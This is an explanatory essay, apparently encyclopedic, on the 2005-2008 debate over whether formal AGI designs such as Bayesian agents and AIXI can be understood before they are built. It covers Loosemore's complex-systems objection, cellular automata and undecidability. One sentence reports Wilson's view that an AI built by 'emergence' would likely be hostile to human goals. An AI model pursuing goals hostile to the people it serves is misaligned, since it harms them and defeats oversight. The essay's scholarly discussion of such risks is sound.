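# Can a design for general intelligence be understood before it is built? The complex-systems objection and the case for testing complete systems

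## Formal designs of intelligence and complex systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to learn and reason across many kinds of tasks, as people do. Some researchers start by defining mathematically what an ideal reasoner would do, then plan a machine that does it or comes close. Such a plan is called a formal design. Its appeal is that the designers can hope to prove things about the machine before anyone switches it on.

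In 2005 the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore objected to the hope of understanding a design for general intelligence before building it. He held that a mind is a system of many interacting parts, and that nobody can know what such a system will do as a whole until somebody builds a complete version and lets it develop in contact with the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of future AI, and several colleagues held instead that people must understand a machine that might outthink its makers before they run it. The disagreement draws on decision theory and the study of complex systems, which are seldom combined.

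### Bayes' rule and expected utility

Most formal designs share a core with two parts, a rule for changing beliefs and a rule for choosing actions. Bayes' rule covers beliefs. It fixes how far a piece of evidence *e* should shift the probability of a hypothesis *h*:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

P(h), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is seen. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence across all hypotheses.

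Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river by a bridge or by a longer route through a ford. It initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to the bridge being open. Its camera then shows no traffic on the bridge. An open bridge looks empty one time in five, and a closed bridge always looks empty. The probability of "open and empty" is therefore 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of "closed and empty" is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Given the empty bridge, the probability that it is open falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.30), or about 0.32.

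The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery over the bridge has a utility of 10, a wasted trip to a closed bridge −5, and the ford 4 whether or not the bridge is open. Before the picture, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which is higher than the ford's. After the picture, the bridge's expected utility is about −0.2, so the robot takes the ford.

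A person wrote in the 0.7 and the list of hypotheses, since neither rule supplies them. This hardly matters for a robot with one river to cross, but a general intelligence would need a starting list that covers any world it might find itself in, and a principled way to spread belief over that list.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed such a list and such a way in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), subtitled "a mathematical top-down approach". The ideal agent in his theory is called AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called the theory the first mathematical theory of general artificial intelligence.

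Hutter starts with an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. If it knew the probabilities that govern the environment, ordinary decision theory would give the best policy, and Hutter notes that this part is not new. His new step is to replace the unknown probabilities with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce. AIXI is the best policy for this mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls it the Bayes-optimal agent for that prior.

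With *a* for actions, *o* for observations and *r* for rewards, as in *Intuitive explanation of AIXI*, the action in cycle *k* is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- *q* is a program, and each program is one hypothesis about the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* pictures the learner in front of a black box, guessing which program inside turns its inputs into outputs.
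- *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, given the agent's actions, print exactly the observations and rewards in question, past ones included. A program that gets the past wrong drops out. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that leave nothing to chance, where the evidence has a probability of either 1 or 0.
- 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight of a program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. It equals the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight.
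- The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given what has come back by then. The outermost "arg max" picks the action to perform now.

An example with two programs shows how the weights affect the agent's choice. Program A is 10 bits long and program B is 13, and both reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, a ratio of eight to one, so if they are the only candidates, the agent gives A a probability of 8/9 and B a probability of 1/9. With one cycle left, the agent must choose between two levers. If A is the true program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. If B is true, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 5.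 The expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, so the agent pulls the left. If the right lever gave 10 under B, its expected reward would be 10/9, and the agent would pull it even though B is less probable.

With two cycles to go and the prize back at 5, the inner maximum starts to matter. Pulling left first is worth 8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 5 = 21/9, because if the left lever fails to pay, A is refuted and the agent switches to the right lever for its second pull. Pulling right first is worth 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 18/9. The agent needs no separate rule for learning from mistakes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, makes the same point about exploration. AIXI explores whenever the expected gain from knowing more outweighs the reward it gives up to explore, and stops once it is sure enough.

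The definition leaves few choices open. Program lengths depend somewhat on the machine *U*, and in a toy case with a gap of three bits, changing *U* could reverse the ranking. The horizon *m* is a real choice because it sets how far ahead the agent looks. Some versions, such as the one in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), also discount distant rewards. AIXI is ideal in a precise but limited sense. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights, as Genewein and colleagues state it, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

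No computer can calculate AIXI's choice. The last sum runs over infinitely many programs, and some of these run forever without printing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can pick out the programs that never finish. Hutter calls this incomputability the major drawback of the model and offers a bounded version that considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. Its computing time grows as t · 2^l. When *l* is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, 2^l is roughly 10^30.

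AIXI defines ideal behaviour but is far from a blueprint. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine. To build a working machine, designers must replace the infinite sum with finite parts: a limited stock of hypotheses, a memory, senses, and some means of forming new concepts. The rules that each part follows are the machine's local mechanisms. The properties the designers want, such as sound reasoning or stable goals, are global behaviour, which belongs to the machine as a whole.

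### Complex, complicated and chaotic

Ant trails show how much a system's behavior can differ from the rules its parts follow. An ant searching for food wanders more or less at random, laying down a scent as it walks. Where the path forks, it tends to take the branch that smells stronger. The scent evaporates with time. If a short branch and a long branch both lead from the nest to the food, most of the ants end up on the short one. Ants that happen to take it return sooner, so scent builds up there faster and draws in more ants, while the scent on the long branch fades. The colony finds the shorter path even though no ant has compared the two branches and the rule each ant follows contains nothing about length.

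Complexity researchers reserve the term "complex system" for a system that shows regular behaviour as a whole which nobody can derive from the rules for its elements. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, describes such systems as having many fairly simple and more or less identical elements that exchange messages, adapt, and take in outside influences.

A complicated system differs from a complex one. A payroll program may have a million lines, more than any one person knows, but programmers wrote in everything it does, and another programmer can trace it with patience. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrated this distinction with a program in COBOL, an old business programming language. The circuits it runs on are simple, like the units of a neural network, but its behaviour is interesting only because of the elaborate organisation people imposed on them. In a neural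 network or among ants, both the elements and the way they combine are simple, and the interesting behaviour seems to arise without anyone designing it.

A system can be chaotic without having many elements. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply by four, and repeat. Starting from 0.300, ten rounds lead to about 0.04. Starting from 0.301, they lead to about 0.62. The rule is short and deterministic, but any error in the starting value soon makes the forecast useless. This sensitivity is characteristic of chaos. Complex systems are characterized by order, as when the ants converge on the short branch from many different starts. In the 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky had called Loosemore's subject "chaos theory", and Loosemore answered that the two are related but that chaos theory has no relevance to AI. By his account, most systems of many adaptive elements become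 chaotic, some settle into a fixed state, and only a small remainder, sometimes described as "on the edge of chaos", show the order that interests complexity researchers.

Researchers have measured some properties of complex systems. Goetz (2005), in *Re: Terms of debate for Complex Systems Issues*, lists earthquakes and avalanches in sandpiles, where the probability of an event of size *s* follows a power law, k / s^c, so small events are common, large ones are rare, and no size is typical. He also describes sharp transitions between regimes. For example, if one fills the squares of an endless grid at random, the filled squares form only finite clusters until their density reaches about 0.593, when an infinite cluster appears. (Goetz gives this figure for squares with eight neighbours, but it belongs to squares with four.) Engineers can rarely use such results to predict what a particular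 machine will do, because the results describe whole classes of system.

The word "derive" in the definition is ambiguous. *Varieties of Emergence* describes the notion usual in complex systems theory, weak emergence, in which facts about the whole are unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. What counts as unexpected depends partly on the observer. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who took part in the 2005 exchange, counted a behaviour as unpredictably emergent if one could predict it from the parts in principle, but only with an extreme amount of computation. Loosemore went further and held that for some systems no such derivation exists. On the plainest reading, a complex system is one whose regular global behaviour nobody *has* derived from its local mechanisms, which leaves open whether anybody could.

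### The dispute on the SL4 list

The exchange took place on SL4, an email list that focused on advanced topics rather than going over the basics again, according to Yudkowsky (2002) in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that dates from 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after selling its Singularity Summit conference (MIRI, 2013). The institute's aim was "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term for a machine more capable than people that reliably acts for their good. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already treated this as a problem of goal design. Michael Wilson, who was working on making such a design run on real hardware, wrote for himself and, to a lesser extent, for the institute. Goertzel, who later founded the AGI conference series and was at one time a director of research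 at the institute, held a position somewhere in between. He favoured studying the goals of AI systems by experiment, and in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* he rejected the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably end in disaster.

The two sides saw themselves as answering different questions. Loosemore asked whether anyone can know, before a complete system has grown up in a real environment, that local mechanisms modelled on good reasoning will add up to a system that reasons well. In *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), he stressed that he did not dispute what such mechanisms could do with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky asked how to build a Friendly machine at all, and he had renounced blind exploration as a way of doing so. In *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) required only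 that the system's goals stay within set bounds, not that anyone be able to predict its individual actions or thoughts. He accepted any degree of complexity, in Loosemore's sense, in the rest of the system.

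## The argument that a design cannot be trusted until it is built

Loosemore made his case on SL4 in September 2005, developed it in a paper of 2007 and defended it on another email list in 2008. It comes to three premises and three conclusions:

- Premise 1: Complex systems show what Loosemore's paper of 2007 named the global-local disconnect, the lack of an analytic route from the rules for the parts to the behaviour of the whole.
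- Premise 2: A machine that learns from the world and forms its own concepts needs many parts that adapt and act on one another. Systems with such parts turn out chaotic, frozen or complex, so a machine of this kind that works is probably complex.
- Premise 3: Formal designers take the behaviour they want from the whole, such as Bayesian reasoning, and write it into the parts.
- Conclusion 1: The likeness between the parts and the wanted behaviour is no evidence that the whole will behave that way.
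- Conclusion 2: Designers find out what they have built only when a complete version has grown up in a real environment.
- Conclusion 3: Nobody can give an absolute guarantee beforehand that the machine will be Friendly.

Loosemore's example of the disconnect was the mathematician John Conway's game Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce still blocks, blinking patterns, five-cell "gliders" that move diagonally across the grid, and "guns" that fire gliders. Loosemore argued that no function exists that takes the rules as input and outputs every such form. He held that mathematics can analytically solve only a tiny fraction of the problems one can write down, and that many of the rest will never be solved.

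He added that the same global patterns turn up in systems with very different local rules. If so, a designer can infer little about which rules to write from the desired pattern. This is also somewhat reassuring, since a designer needs only one set of rules that works.

The premise about learning machines depends on where concepts come from. A programmer who writes a symbol for "bridge" into the delivery robot's software also writes the code that decides which camera images count as a bridge, and so does much of the robot's thinking for it. A general intelligence would have to form that concept itself, along with thousands of others that nobody foresaw. Loosemore granted that a Bayesian core might be as predictable as any ordinary program. He expected the complexity to come from the machinery that learns concepts and ties them to things in the world, because that machinery adapts the most.

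Yudkowsky agreed that designers had usually supplied the concepts themselves. He recalled that E. T. Jaynes, a physicist and champion of Bayesian methods, wrote about an imaginary robot that comes with its hypotheses ready-made. But he thought Bayesian theory could also explain how concepts are learned, since AIXI could learn to walk across a room. However, AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Loosemore was asking about machines with limited computing power.

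He predicted that such a machine would run smoothly for a while on a few well-structured pieces of knowledge from its programmer, then gradually stop working. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a pattern made for a flat one. The angles of a triangle on a football pitch add up to 180 degrees, as near as anyone can measure, but a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe from each other, has three right angles. Someone who had only measured triangles on pitches would not expect this.

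### Bayesian parts and a Bayesian whole

Loosemore also appealed to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. He argued that a machine with Bayesian parts that was also Bayesian as a whole would be a "freak", because complexity researchers had never seen a complex system behave the same way at both levels.

A small example shows how much of this is right. Suppose the delivery robot has two modules that watch the bridge, and each applies Bayes' rule. As before, one sighting of an empty bridge lowers the probability that it is open from 0.7 to about 0.32. The second module independently observes that the bridge is empty and lowers the probability from 0.32 to about 0.09. The robot as a whole has also followed Bayes' rule exactly, so it is not freakish for a rule to hold for both the parts and the whole.

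Now suppose both modules look at the same picture. Each applies the same formula as before, so the robot counts one piece of evidence twice and again ends up at 0.09, when the right answer is 0.32.

An engineer can find this mistake on paper. But in a machine with thousands of modules that pass their conclusions round in loops, evidence may return to its source by routes that nobody has listed, and it may be impossible to work out how overconfident the machine will become. So Loosemore was right that Bayesian parts do not ensure a Bayesian whole. The outcome depends on how the parts are connected, though, and designers choose the connections. Wilson wanted to restrict how components could interact, so that any combination of rational components would be rational. He thought this was hard but probably possible, and as of 2005 he had not demonstrated it.

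Loosemore was also less certain that a learning machine must be complex than his boldest sentences suggest. In a postscript to the argument in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), he allowed that a full Bayesian AGI might turn out not to be complex, which he said would be extraordinarily interesting. In the 2007 paper, he required only "some amount" of complexity in intelligent systems. In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (Loosemore, 2013), he called human cognition "almost certainly a partial complex system".

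### Four features and Ed Porter's counterexamples

In April 2008 Loosemore tried to say which mechanisms make a system impossible to design. On his blog he listed four features of the way a system's parts behave:

- Memory: a part uses stored information about what it was doing earlier when it decides what to do now.
- Development: a part changes its character over time, for example by adapting.
- Identity: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part in it, as well as on their types.
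- Nonlinearity: the functions that describe the behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so effects are far from proportional to their causes.

Village gossip has the four features that Loosemore thought were enough to keep a system from being understood. People remember old slights, they change as they age, it matters who said what to whom, and a small remark may pass unnoticed or end a friendship. Loosemore claimed that nobody would find a natural or engineered system that had all four and that anyone understood.

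Ed Porter, a member of the email list where Loosemore announced the post, thought this was plainly false. At first he could not think of a counterexample, and he asked the other members for help. He guessed that Soar and LIDA, two programs that apply one general architecture to many kinds of task, had all four features and, after some experimentation, worked roughly as their designers intended. His most developed example was Google's computing infrastructure, which stored vast amounts of information, adapted its indexes automatically, distinguished between individual users, and made many nonlinear decisions, such as how to handle different forms of a word. By Porter's account, it had run for about a decade and remained remarkably stable.

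Loosemore answered that he had claimed only that nobody could extend narrow AI systems into general ones, not that narrow systems could not work. He argued that the effects of complexity would dominate once a system had to manage on its own for a lifetime. Until then, he said, researchers hid these effects by "mollycoddling" their systems with short runs, restricted environments and concepts supplied by hand.

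Porter called this a substantial retraction. He pointed out that the blog post had set no lower limit on size, and that Loosemore now gave no way to tell how large a system had to be, or how much of each feature it needed, before design became impossible. Porter was right about this, although some of his examples were guesses and he was hostile to Loosemore, whom he accused elsewhere in the exchange of spreading fear and doubt about other people's projects. An email filter that learns from each user has a little of all four features, and its engineers know fairly well what it will do. Because the features come in degrees, we can't tell whether a particular design is beyond understanding just by checking whether it has them.

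In a separate discussion of the 2007 paper, Loosemore gave a more careful version of the argument. He conceded that no fixed set of features always produces complexity, though he observed that in the systems people had studied, when the parts depend on one another in tangled, nonlinear ways, the whole usually shows some regularities that nobody can analyse. This is a reason to expect trouble in a learning machine, but it does not show that designing one is impossible. Porter accepted that getting all the parts of a very large AI to work together might prove extremely difficult.

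### The concept-builder example

Loosemore illustrated his fear most clearly with an invented case, which he described to the same list. In it, evolution is improving simple nervous systems when it arrives at units called concept-builders. These units fight one another constantly, and most are asleep at any given moment. Some produce offspring, and some become obsessed with what a small cluster of other units is doing.

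In Loosemore's story, the system works because of the fighting, though much of it looks orderly from outside. One unit seems to stand for "chair" and another for "upside-down", and when units have offspring, two concepts seem to have combined into a new one. An engineer would be tempted to build a tidy version, in which every unit had a precise meaning and new concepts formed by clear rules. Loosemore imagined that perhaps 99 per cent of the system would make sense and 1 per cent would look like pointless noise, but that its intelligence would collapse without that 1 per cent.

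The engineer might hope to build the tidy version first and add the missing part later. Loosemore said this would fail, because what the missing mechanisms do for the system would bear no relation to what they look like. The engineer would have to go through a catalogue of all possible mechanisms, any of which might be the one. He saw three options for a designer in this position:

1. Build the tidy version and hope. If the story is true, it will never work.
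2. Build the tidy version and search for what it lacks. This could conceivably work, but the search might take a planet-sized computer and as much time as evolution needed. Loosemore put Goertzel in this group.
3. Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, where evolution has already done the searching, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

How bad the second option is depends on whether a partly correct design would work noticeably better. Suppose the tidy version lacks ten mechanisms, and there are a hundred candidates for each. If the machine improves only when all ten are right, the engineer has 10^20 combinations to search. If each correct choice brings a small improvement by itself, a thousand trials are enough. Loosemore's catalogue is an example of the first case. But evolution works by keeping small improvements, so it could not have searched such a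 catalogue any better than an engineer. If evolution found the concept-builders, at least some of the steps towards them must have been improvements themselves, and an engineer's search could use such steps too. They might still be hard to reach from the tidy design, since evolution started somewhere else.

Loosemore presented this as an argument about risk. He asked how likely it was that intelligent systems are complex, and what would happen if researchers ignored the problem and it turned out to be real. He concluded that they should assume the worst. He did not claim that intelligent systems are definitely complex or that ignoring complexity would definitely be a catastrophe. His theory left him little choice but to argue from risk, because in the 2007 paper he held that the global-local disconnect would prevent anyone from proving, even in principle, that the mind is a complex system.

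Assuming the worst is a demanding rule, however. Suppose a formal design has a 30 per cent chance of success if the story is false and none if it is true, while imitating the brain has a 10 per cent chance either way. If the story has a 60 per cent chance of being true, formal design succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is slightly better than imitation. If the story has a 70 per cent chance of being true, that probability drops to 0.09 and imitation is better. These numbers are invented, but they show that a serious risk of complexity is a reason to spread the effort over several approaches, and a reason to give up formal design only if the risk is very high.

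Wilson thought that someone might well build an AI through "emergence", with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and that it would very probably be hostile to human goals. The third option offers little reassurance to anyone who assumes the worst about such machines.

### Epicycles and ellipses

In the best-known part of the 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky challenged Loosemore to name three subtleties of real intelligence. He bet that he could describe how Bayes' rule, expected utility and AIXI's way of weighting programs would handle them, given infinite computing power. Loosemore replied that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer. In Ptolemy's system, planets move on small circles, called epicycles, whose centres travel along larger circles. With an infinite number of epicycles, he said, Ptolemy's followers could have accounted for any irregularity in the heavens and still been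 wrong about what moves the planets.

Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. He asked Loosemore to imagine that planets really moved in ellipses, but ellipses took too much computation to use. Astronomers would then have to use epicycles as an approximation, and they would do it much better if they remembered that the true path was an ellipse. In his version of the analogy, Bayesian probability is the ellipse, and the less demanding methods that a real machine has to use are the epicycles. Loosemore had compared Bayesian probability to the epicycles.

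Loosemore's analogy shows that a good fit reveals little about the cause of a motion, because enough circles can trace almost any path. Likewise, the fact that AIXI could cope with almost anything reveals little about how a machine with limited computing power would cope. But astronomers were trying to discover a mechanism that already existed, while an engineer chooses one. Loosemore's point therefore counts most against people who treat Bayes' rule as an account of how human minds work. Someone who builds a Bayesian machine knows its mechanism and can be wrong only about what the machine will do.

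Yudkowsky's version shows that an exact standard is useful even when computing it is impractical, because engineers can use it to tell a good approximation from a bad one. He compared this to building an aeroplane, where knowing how to measure lift is not enough, but anyone who cannot measure it is unlikely to succeed. His argument does not show that good approximations stay good once an engineer has joined them into a machine, which was the point at issue. The robot described earlier counts one picture twice even though both of its modules are flawless.

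Loosemore also compared himself to Copernicus. He quoted an astronomy textbook that said the evidence did not at first favour Copernicus over Ptolemy, and that Copernicus's model ended up with at least as many circles as its rivals. Copernicus could only appeal to elegance, and Loosemore said he was doing something similar. But astronomers settled the matter only after Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and predicted the positions of the planets far better. Loosemore had no comparable result to offer in 2005. He believed there were other ways to build an AGI, but refused to discuss them until his opponents had understood the objection.

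### Three meanings of "cannot derive"

Loosemore's claims about whether global regularities can be derived varied in strength. In 2005 he wrote that they "do not appear to be derivable", then a few paragraphs later that no function exists that would derive them for the Game of Life. His 2007 paper calls derivation "virtually impossible". Goertzel had claimed only that it would be extremely resource-intensive.

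Life supports Goertzel's wording better than Loosemore's, because its regular forms can be derived from its rules, but there is no short cut. A crude method is to list every pattern that fits into a small box, run each one for a few generations, and keep those that reappear, whether in the same place or further along. A box of three cells by three holds 2^9 = 512 patterns, and four generations are enough to find the glider among them. Ever larger boxes and longer runs would eventually reveal every stationary, repeating or travelling form, but the number of patterns becomes too large to search in practice. The first glider gun discovered takes up a box of 36 cells by 9, which has room for more than 10^97 patterns.

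If a machine's behaviour is difficult but not impossible to derive from its design, Loosemore's advice about method is sensible, because running a complicated machine may well be the easiest way to learn what it does. But the difficulty depends on the question and on the design. A designer can establish one important fact about a machine without listing everything it might do, and can give up some performance to make that fact easier to establish.

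If nobody has yet derived the machine's behaviour, there is good reason not to trust it today. That doesn't settle whether it could be trusted next year, or whether to build it. Loosemore would say the designers should run a complete version and see what it does. Yudkowsky could accept the same premise and say they should do more theory and leave the machine switched off.

The final and strictest reading is that the behaviour cannot be derived at all. This cannot be true of a finite machine that runs for a fixed time in a known environment, because a large enough computer could simulate the whole run. But mathematical results show that it can be true of open-ended questions, such as whether a machine will *ever* do a certain thing. An absolute guarantee answers an open-ended question, so Loosemore's conclusion about guarantees depends on this strict reading. Running the machine would not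 provide the guarantee either, because every test ends. Loosemore seems to have accepted this, since he left room for other "indications" of Friendliness and called the search for absolute guarantees a waste of time.

So his two main conclusions rest on different premises. The great effort needed to derive a system's behavior from its design is enough to justify his advice to build and test. To rule out guarantees, he would have to show that the property at stake, such as goals that stay within set bounds, cannot be derived for the particular design. An example like the Game of Life cannot show this, because nobody designed it to have such a property.

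### Whether evidence could settle the matter

Loosemore wrote in 2008 that if the complex systems problem was real and researchers ignored it, they would never come across clear evidence of it. They would start new approaches, make progress in narrow areas, fail to combine the pieces, and conclude each time that AI was harder than they had thought. He added that the previous fifty years of AI looked exactly like this.

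The same fifty years could also be explained by general intelligence being hard to build and computers being slow. Suppose someone starts out giving each explanation a probability of 0.5. Decades of stalled projects were certain if the complex systems problem is real, and perhaps 90 per cent likely if AI is merely hard. By Bayes' rule, the record raises the probability of Loosemore's explanation only from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53, because the failures were likely under both explanations.

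Success would be much more informative than failure, because a formal design that met Loosemore's own criteria would refute him. The machine would have to form more and more abstract concepts in areas far from its original programming, through contact with a non-trivial environment, and its designers would have to achieve this without any code liable to make it complex. His theory is therefore testable in principle, but mostly by designs that succeed.

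Even this test has two weaknesses. After Porter's examples, Loosemore could class any working system as narrow, because he had not said how general a system must be, or how long it must run, before complexity takes over. There was also no agreed measure of complexity, so he could say that any machine that succeeded had been complex all along. A proper test would have required him to settle both points in advance. The long failure that he cited in his favour has also ended, since AI systems are now far more general than any that existed in 2008. Most of that progress came from training large networks and trying them out, and very little came from formal designs of the kind he attacked.

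One part of the theory does allow a positive test. If minds depend on mechanisms that make no sense at the level of concepts, then small changes to apparently meaningless details should sometimes greatly change how well a complete system thinks. Researchers can check this by building many variants and comparing them, which is close to the experimental programme Loosemore later proposed.

### The stronger claim that machine general intelligence is impossible

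Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further and argue from complexity that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), keeps the core argument of the first (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022). In their view, an AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's, and the only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. They say this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and that nobody can build such a model for complex systems, including this one. They conclude that there will never be an AGI. They compare the idea to a perpetual motion machine and rule out even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

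Loosemore would have agreed that the human mind is at least partly complex and that nobody can derive its behaviour, but he denied that this makes AGI impossible. He thought that people could build a mind without a predictive model of it by staying close to the human design and experimenting. The demand for a predictive model is a weak point in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The computer scientist William Rapaport notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) that people build steam engines and computers even where they cannot analyse them mathematically.

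Rapaport's main objection concerns the word "cannot". It may mean that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, which he calls the epistemic sense, or that no such method could exist, the logical sense. Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs the logical sense, and they say they mean it. Their example of mathematical impossibility is Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will finish. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a procedure exists, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. He finds surveys of existing methods, phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model", and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be developed. He likens the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that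 no ladder is long enough.

He also doubts that an AGI needs a complete model of a brain. The AGI has to perform within the range of human ability, and people get by on partial models of the world. A balloonist, for example, does not calculate the motion of every atom of gas in the balloon.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They think people cannot model a complex system well enough for engineering at any level of exactness, because human mathematics can capture only regularities, and systems like the brain keep changing in ways that follow no regular pattern. This answers the complaint about perfection but not the larger objection. The limit on human mathematical skill, which they think probably has biological roots, is a hypothesis about people that nobody has proved as a theorem.

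One of Landgrebe and Smith's more specific claims has held up poorly. In the first edition of their book, they argued that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it said. After ChatGPT's release, Landgrebe and Smith maintained that nothing had changed, because the program only computes likely sequences of symbols.

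Landgrebe and Smith also define complexity differently from Loosemore, so the two arguments support each other less than they seem to. They class every engineered machine, including ChatGPT and the game of Life, as a "logic system" that is predictable in principle. For Loosemore, Life was the simplest example of a complex system, and his whole warning was that a computer program can become one.

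## When the behaviour of a whole can be derived from its rules

Loosemore's first premise was that the behaviour of a complex system cannot be derived analytically from the rules for its parts. Cellular automata are a good test of this because their rules are short and anyone can run them. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once. Every cell follows the same rule, which determines its next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Loosemore's own example, Conway's Life, is a cellular automaton.

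### Gliders and undecidable questions

Four steps of Life's rules (survival with two or three live neighbours, birth with exactly three) do the following to a glider, with # for a live cell:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
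```

After step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so the next four steps must repeat the move, and a glider on an otherwise empty grid will travel for ever. This global behaviour can be derived from the rules in a minute, even though they contain nothing about movement.

Gliders also make it possible to build a computer inside Life. A glider gun emits a steady stream of gliders, and a signal can use a glider as a 1 and a gap as a 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other. If the stream from a gun crosses an incoming signal, each glider in the signal removes one from the stream and each gap lets one through, so the stream comes out as the signal with its 1s and 0s swapped. Conway showed how to add the other logical operations and a memory. Life is therefore universal,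 meaning that it can run any computer program given the right starting pattern.

Turing's result about programs that never finish then applies to Life as well. Suppose a procedure could determine, for any starting pattern, whether a chosen cell will ever come alive. For any program, one could build a pattern that runs it and sends a glider into the chosen cell when the program finishes. The procedure would then reveal whether the program finishes. But no procedure can do that for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, then runs for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "never finishes". Either answer would be wrong. Mathematicians call a question undecidable when no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

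The theorem is about procedures that must work for every pattern, and plenty of particular patterns, such as the glider, have futures that anyone can prove. Nor does it apply to questions with a deadline, which a long enough run always answers. On a finite grid even the open-ended questions are decidable, because *n* cells have only 2^n possible states and the pattern must start repeating itself within that many steps. (This is little practical help. With 1,000 cells, 2^n is about 10^301.)

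An engineer can look for a design for a mind that permits a proof. Undecidability would rule out a guarantee about the machine only if every useful design resisted proof, and Turing's argument does not imply that.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle, computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no way of predicting its behaviour takes significantly less work than running it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, contrasts this with the old assumption that a clever enough scientist with the right model can always predict what a system will do faster than the system evolves.

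If a process is irreducible, we can still find its state at step one million by running a million steps, so the difficulty is the amount of computation. An undecidable question has no method that answers it in every case, and there may be no number of steps after which we can stop and conclude that the answer is no.

Recent work on the Busy Beaver problem shows that being able to skip ahead in a machine's run does not always settle whether the machine will halt. The problem is to find the longest that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape, can run before halting if it has a given number of internal states. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, that looks for regularities in six-state machines not yet known to halt or run forever. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind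 самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system found rules for 11 machines that each cover many steps at once, and proved them in the proof checker Lean. These rules make it possible to skip ahead in the machines' runs, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 ever halts.

We can infer less about either problem from universality than people often suppose. Wolfram points out that a system is universal if, for any given computation, some starting conditions make the system reproduce it. This does not determine what the system does from one particular start, or how long it takes to reach a particular result. So even a proof that a learning machine was universal would not show that its behaviour was hard to predict from the state its designers start it in.

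### Rule 90 has a formula

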